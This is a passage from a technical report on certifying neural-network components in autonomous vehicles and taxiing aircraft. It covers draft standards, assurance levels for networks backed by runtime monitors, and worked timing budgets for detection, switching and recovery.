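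The industry standard that would explain how to comply, ED-324/ARP6983, is still a draft. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the US are writing it together. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and example applications are due in mid-2027, along with a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

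*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes the standard's W-shaped development process. The first V covers designing and validating the learned model, and the second covers implementing and verifying it on the target hardware. The standard reuses much of DO-178C, and regulators are likely to accept it as a way to comply with the new rules. An applicant with a good monitor would therefore probably still have to complete this process for the network.

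Cars already have ISO/PAS 8800. According to *GURU*, the US nuclear regulator is more cautious and expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety.

### Whether the network can have a lower assurance level

A monitor should arguably reduce the work required on the network. Torens and colleagues explain that existing standards let designers divide responsibility between components and develop each to a lower level, provided no common fault can defeat them all. They cite one design in which a level C monitor supervises two dissimilar level D components. EASA says that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations, but that the effort should match the risk and how far people rely on the AI. If a trusted backup is always ready, the aircraft relies less on the network.

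The argument is much weaker for monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs or low confidence. The monitor has to meet the highest assurance level required of the function, but many of these monitors are statistical models fitted to training data. An applicant who cannot assure the network to level A will have much the same difficulty with such a monitor.

They also miss too many errors. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours. A monitor that misses 76 per cent of errors, like the one in the example, would reduce this to about once in 1,300 hours, while the limit for a catastrophic failure is once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Rushby's argument about a "possibly perfect" monitor doesn't apply here, because this monitor is known to be imperfect. It could apply to a simple envelope check that uses an independent sensor.

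Christensen and colleagues report that developers have shown some learned components, including one that classifies runway signs, to be compatible with conventional assurance up to level C. Above that level, the usual verification methods are not enough. They also cite a literature review that concluded that no single method is sufficient at every level of criticality, and that runtime monitoring meets only some of the objectives.

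Whether a monitor can support approval therefore depends heavily on the task. Taxiing is a good candidate because a wheel sensor and GPS can check the aircraft's motion, and the backup can stop the aircraft. Vision-based landing is much harder to approve because the monitor may have no independent view of the runway, and the aircraft cannot stop in the air.

If a network's approval relies on a monitor, the monitor becomes part of the approved design, and the operator can no longer treat it as an optional addition that doesn't affect the host's evidence. Retraining the network may invalidate the monitor's limits, and changing the monitor may remove the justification for the network's lower level, so the impact analysis for a change to either must cover both.

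## Whether a monitored learned component can react in time

If the approval of a neural network relies on a monitor, it also relies on the monitor being fast enough. A monitor could detect every mistake the network makes while taxiing an aircraft, and the aircraft could still leave the runway before the backup takes effect. To prevent this, the whole response has to fit into the time available:

sampling delay + detection time + switching time + recovery time ≤ time from violation to hazard

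The sampling delay is the wait until the monitor next reads its data, and the detection time is how long it then takes to raise the alarm. Their sum is the detection latency. The switching time runs from the alarm until the backup is in control. The recovery time runs from then until the aircraft stops getting closer to danger.

The monitor has to raise the alarm early, as with the two aircraft that had to stay 5 miles apart, so it can't just check the property that engineers want to guarantee. In 2013, Clark and colleagues knew of no general method for working out what to check instead.

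### The taxiing calculation

Suppose an aircraft follows the centreline with 4 metres to spare on each side. A mistake by its network then makes it drift sideways at 1.5 metres per second. (An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second would drift this fast if its heading were off by about 17 degrees.) At that rate, the aircraft reaches the edge of its margin after 4 / 1.5 = 2.67 seconds.

The camera takes ten images a second, and the monitor raises an alarm after five bad images in a row. Detection takes up to 0.5 seconds from the first bad image, because the next four images take 0.4 seconds to arrive and the last one takes up to 0.1 seconds to process.

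| | Ten images a second | Five images a second |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling delay | 0.10 s | 0.20 s |
| Detection time | 0.50 s | 1.00 s |
| Switching time | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| Recovery time | 1.50 s | 1.50 s |
| Total | 2.15 s | 2.75 s |
| Sideways drift | 3.2 m | 4.1 m |

At ten images a second, the aircraft stays within its margin. The second column shows the case where the monitor shares a graphics processor (GPU) with the network. If the network needs 60 milliseconds per image and the monitor needs 55, each passes its own test because it finishes within the 100 milliseconds between images. Together they need 115 milliseconds, so the software skips every second image. The aircraft then leaves its margin, even though the switch and the backup also pass their tests.

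The calculation assumes that the aircraft drifts at full speed until recovery is complete. If its sideways speed instead fell steadily to zero over those 1.5 seconds, it would drift only 3.0 metres in total, even at five images a second. To use that figure, an applicant would need evidence about the steering and brakes, including on a wet surface.

### How the terms affect one another

The sampling delay depends on the longest gap between images the monitor processes. This gap may be longer than the camera's nominal interval because each skipped image adds another interval.

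Detection time depends on the same rate if engineers define the window as a number of images. Shortening the window from five images to three would bring the total at the lower rate to 2.35 seconds, which is fast enough, but noise would cause more false alarms.

How soon a monitor can detect a violation also depends on how the rule is worded. "The heading error must stay below 10 degrees" fails at the first bad reading, but "The heading error must fall below 8 degrees within 10 seconds" can't fail until the 10 seconds are up. Aurandt and colleagues rewrote part of R2U2, the monitor used in the taxiing study, so that it reports as soon as the readings show whether the rule was met, whereas the older version sometimes waited for data it didn't need. Many reports now come earlier, but the second rule still takes 10 seconds to fail.

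In that study, He and colleagues say R2U2 typically runs once or ten times a second. One of their rules ignores an out-of-range heading estimate if it lasts less than 2 seconds. If that filter replaced the five-image window in the example, the total would be 3.65 seconds at ten checks a second, and the aircraft would drift 5.5 metres. Their simulated aircraft had a much wider limit of 40 feet (about 12 metres), so the filter may have suited it.

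Where engineers put the monitor's code also affects timing. Nelissen, Pereira and Pinho (2015), in *A Novel Run-Time Monitoring Architecture for Safe and Efficient Inline Monitoring*, give the example of a task with a WCET of 15 milliseconds, which rises to at least 20 milliseconds if the task calls a 5-millisecond monitoring routine. A separate monitor that reads events from a buffer avoids this increase, but events may wait in the buffer before the monitor reads them. If all the tasks share one buffer, the tasks may also have to wait for each other.

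Switching to the backup can take only milliseconds if it is already running with fresh sensor data. But keeping it running uses processor time, which may slow the network and the monitor.

Recovery time depends on how long detection and switching take, because the aircraft goes further off course the longer a fault lasts before the backup takes over. Engineers who test the backup from a small heading error will underestimate the recovery time. They need to test it from the worst state the aircraft could reach during detection and switching.

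### Timing a neural network

A neural network should in principle be easier to time than ordinary software. Most image-processing networks do nearly the same multiplications and additions for every image, so they have no rarely used branch that takes ten times as long.

ACETONE, a tool that uses this property, turns a trained network into plain C code that static analysis can bound. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for processors with several cores, tested on an image-recognition network based on an older design called GoogLeNet. The WCET bound fell by only 8 per cent, from 29.0 billion cycles on one core to 26.8 billion on four, because two early layers that ACETONE could not divide between cores account for 83 per cent of the cycles. In the part that could run in parallel, the bound fell by 46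 per cent.

On a real four-core board, the whole network also ran 8 per cent faster, and the parallel part 31 per cent faster. The bounds are for a different processor because the analysis tool did not support the board's, so the two sets of cycle counts can't be compared. The method accounts for interference between cores only by adding a margin to each WCET. In the measurements, one layer took far longer than usual in one run out of ten, which a shorter test could easily have missed.

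These cycle counts are high for a taxiing aircraft. At a billion cycles per second, 26.8 billion cycles would take about 27 seconds, while the camera in the example allows a tenth of a second per image. The board was much faster than that, but the parallel part alone still took 186 million cycles, or 0.19 seconds at the same clock speed.

Arithmetic can make timing hard to guarantee even for small networks. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) describes a controller for a model racing car that had to produce a command every 100 milliseconds. Without a particular software library, the time taken by floating-point calculations was too hard to predict for the analysis to guarantee this deadline.

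A GPU or another accelerator would run the network much faster, but with timing that is harder to bound. Manufacturers often don't document how a GPU chooses between work from different programs, so engineers may not know how long the network could wait for the monitor. On many embedded chips, the GPU also shares memory with the processor cores, so it can suffer the kind of interference described earlier for multicore processors. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbus, say that aviation is not yet ready to use dedicated accelerators.

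The code around the network can vary more in execution time than the network does. Object detectors often report the same object several times, and a later step compares the reports in pairs to remove duplicates. Ten reports make 45 pairs, while 1,000 make 499,500. A crowded scene, where a fast response may matter most, can therefore take much longer to process than an empty one. A WCET bound for the network alone doesn't include this step.

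### Delays in driving software

Much of the public data on complete systems comes from Autoware, an open-source driving system. It runs on ROS 2, robot software that passes messages between separate programs. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) reports the measured time from sensor data to driving decision on a full-size vehicle. The figures exclude the sensor's own delay and the time the brakes or steering take to respond.

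| Stage | Average time | Part spent passing messages |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing sensor data | 91 ms | 76 ms |
| Finding the vehicle's position | 31 ms | 12 ms |
| Detecting objects | 281 ms | 169 ms |
| Planning | 119 ms | 112 ms |
| Total | 522 ms | 369 ms |

About 70 per cent of the delay came from passing messages, so timing only the algorithms would have left most of it out. At 64 kilometres per hour, a car travels 9.3 metres in 522 milliseconds.

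He and Shi give a total of 1,037 milliseconds for the 99th percentile and 1,418 for the maximum, each calculated by adding the figures for the four stages. Adding the maximums is a reasonable way to get a cautious overall maximum, but adding the 99th percentiles doesn't give the overall 99th percentile, and up to 4 per cent of runs could take longer than 1,037 milliseconds. At least one entry must also be wrong, because the 99th percentile for object detection is higher than its maximum. The figures are still good enough to show that the slowest responses take far longer than the average.

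Suppose the taxiing aircraft's software takes as long as Autoware to process the last image, but still handles ten images a second by working on several at once. With the average delay of 0.52 seconds instead of 0.1, the total response would take 2.57 seconds, and the aircraft would stay within its margin. A delay of 1.04 seconds would bring the total to 3.09 seconds, which is too long to keep the aircraft within that margin.

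Software in the same vehicle also fell behind its sensor. The laser scanner produced about ten scans a second, but getting each scan through the positioning software took 122 milliseconds on average, so that software produced only 7.5 results a second. When He and Shi replaced the message system for this part with one that uses shared memory, the delay fell below 100 milliseconds and the rate rose to 9.5 results a second. They estimate, partly by projection, that doing the same throughout would cut the average total delay to 290 milliseconds.

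Scheduling can also greatly affect the delay. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) reports the delay from the laser scanners to the collision estimator in a simulated version of Autoware. It stayed within 100 milliseconds with the default scheduler, and the worst case stayed under 25 milliseconds when priorities were based on rates or deadlines. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes tests in which variable processor speeds and hyperthreading, where one core runs two programs at once, both increased Autoware's delay. An operator could therefore invalidate a measured delay by changing a power-saving setting.

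Engineers can also monitor these delays in service. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) mentions TILDE, a tool that tracks how old each message's data is and detects missed deadlines as they happen. Such a tool could signal a taxiing aircraft to slow down when its software falls behind, before the network makes a mistake.

A remote operator is a poor backup for the first few seconds. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports an average delay of about 500 milliseconds for a prototype vehicle driven over commercial 4G and 5G networks. The delay includes both sending video to the operator and sending the command to the vehicle. Adding it to the 2.15 seconds in the taxiing example would leave the operator about 0.02 seconds to notice the problem and react. It makes more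 sense to stop the aircraft and then contact an operator, an option given by He and colleagues.

### Predicting where the vehicle could go

A monitor can gain time by looking ahead. In reachability analysis, software calculates every state a vehicle could reach within a certain time, allowing for uncertainty about its position, motion and surroundings. If none of those states is unsafe, the monitor leaves the network in control.

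Engineers usually do reachability analysis at design time because it takes so much computation. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) ran it on a moving one-tenth-scale model car. The car chose a command every 50 milliseconds, and the monitor had 25 milliseconds to look 1 second ahead. They chose 1 second based on how long the car took to stop from speeds below 1.5 metres per second.

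The software first covers the possible paths with ten boxes, one for each tenth of a second. If it has time left, it repeats the calculation with twice as many boxes, which fit the paths more closely. Suppose the first round takes 1 millisecond and each later round takes twice as long as the last. Four rounds then take 15 milliseconds, and the software stops there because a fifth would take another 16. Every completed round gives a safe answer if the model of the car is right, but the early rounds are more likely to raise false alarms.

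This is a practical way to fit a hard calculation into a fixed time, but the demonstration did not guarantee that the time limit would be met. The car ran ordinary Linux rather than a real-time operating system, and Musau and colleagues accepted that it would occasionally miss a deadline. They also did not formally verify the backup controller.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, moved most of the work to design time. They calculated the region of states from which each backup could bring a delivery robot back to its path without straying more than 1 metre from it, which took about 100 minutes per backup. During operation, the monitor only had to predict the robot's next state and check whether it was in the stored region.

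Over 81,749 decisions, this took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, well within the robot's 50-millisecond cycle. But the worst case was about 147 times the average, and Jäger and colleagues say the difference needs a formal timing analysis.

The limiting factor turned out to be how far ahead the monitor looked. In an idealised simulation, one cycle was enough, and the robot stayed within 0.98 metres of its path. The real robot did much worse when the team deliberately reversed its steering commands:

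| How far ahead the monitor looked | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m |

Only the 0.75-second look-ahead kept the robot within 1 metre in every test. The extra look-ahead made up for wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits, which the team's model left out. In a more realistic simulation, 0.5 seconds had seemed to be enough.

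### How slow detection shrinks the safe region

The region from which a backup can recover depends on the vehicle and the backup. The region in which the network may stay in control must be smaller, because the vehicle keeps moving while the monitor detects the problem and switches to the backup.

In the taxiing example, the aircraft drifts 3.2 metres before it recovers, so it stays within its margin if it is no more than about 0.8 metres from the centreline when the drift begins. At five images a second, with the same backup, it drifts 4.1 metres and leaves its margin even if it starts on the centreline.

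A smaller region also makes the system less useful, because the monitor takes control from the network more often. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) reports that a cautious region kept a robot within 0.9 metres of its path but lowered its average speed. The robot also had to stay under backup control for 12.45 seconds after each switch.

Several backups help somewhat. Jäger and colleagues combined a slow backup controller, which could recover from more states, with a faster one. In simulation, this let the original controller keep control up to 0.71 metres from the path, compared with 0.60 or 0.66 metres with either backup alone. On the real robot, however, this combination was the only configuration that failed at the 0.5-second setting.

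### Whether slow vehicles have time to spare

These delays may hardly matter for slow vehicles. If the taxiing aircraft drifted at 0.75 metres per second instead of 1.5, it would have 5.3 seconds to react, and even the 2.75-second response would be fast enough. A farm vehicle in an empty field can stop at any time and has tens of metres to spare, so a half-second delay is probably unimportant.

But a low speed does not guarantee enough time to react if the margin is also small. Jäger and colleagues' robot had a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, and it still needed to look 0.75 seconds ahead to stay within 1 metre of its path.

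Slowing down also doesn't shorten the distance the aircraft drifts before a monitor with a distance threshold raises an alarm. Suppose the monitor compares the network's estimate of position with GPS and raises an alarm when they differ by 1 metre. If the network keeps reporting that the aircraft is on the centreline, the aircraft has to drift 1 metre before the alarm, whatever its speed. That leaves 3 metres, or 2 seconds at the original speed, so the 2.15-second response is now too slow. At half the speed it leaves 4 seconds, which is enough.

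The reply therefore holds when the remaining distance, divided by the highest possible speed, is well above the longest response time measured with all the software running. The vehicle also needs a monitor that will detect the fault and a backup that can make the vehicle safe. The speed limit then becomes part of the evidence for approval, so an operator who later raises it has to repeat the calculation, even if the software stays the same.
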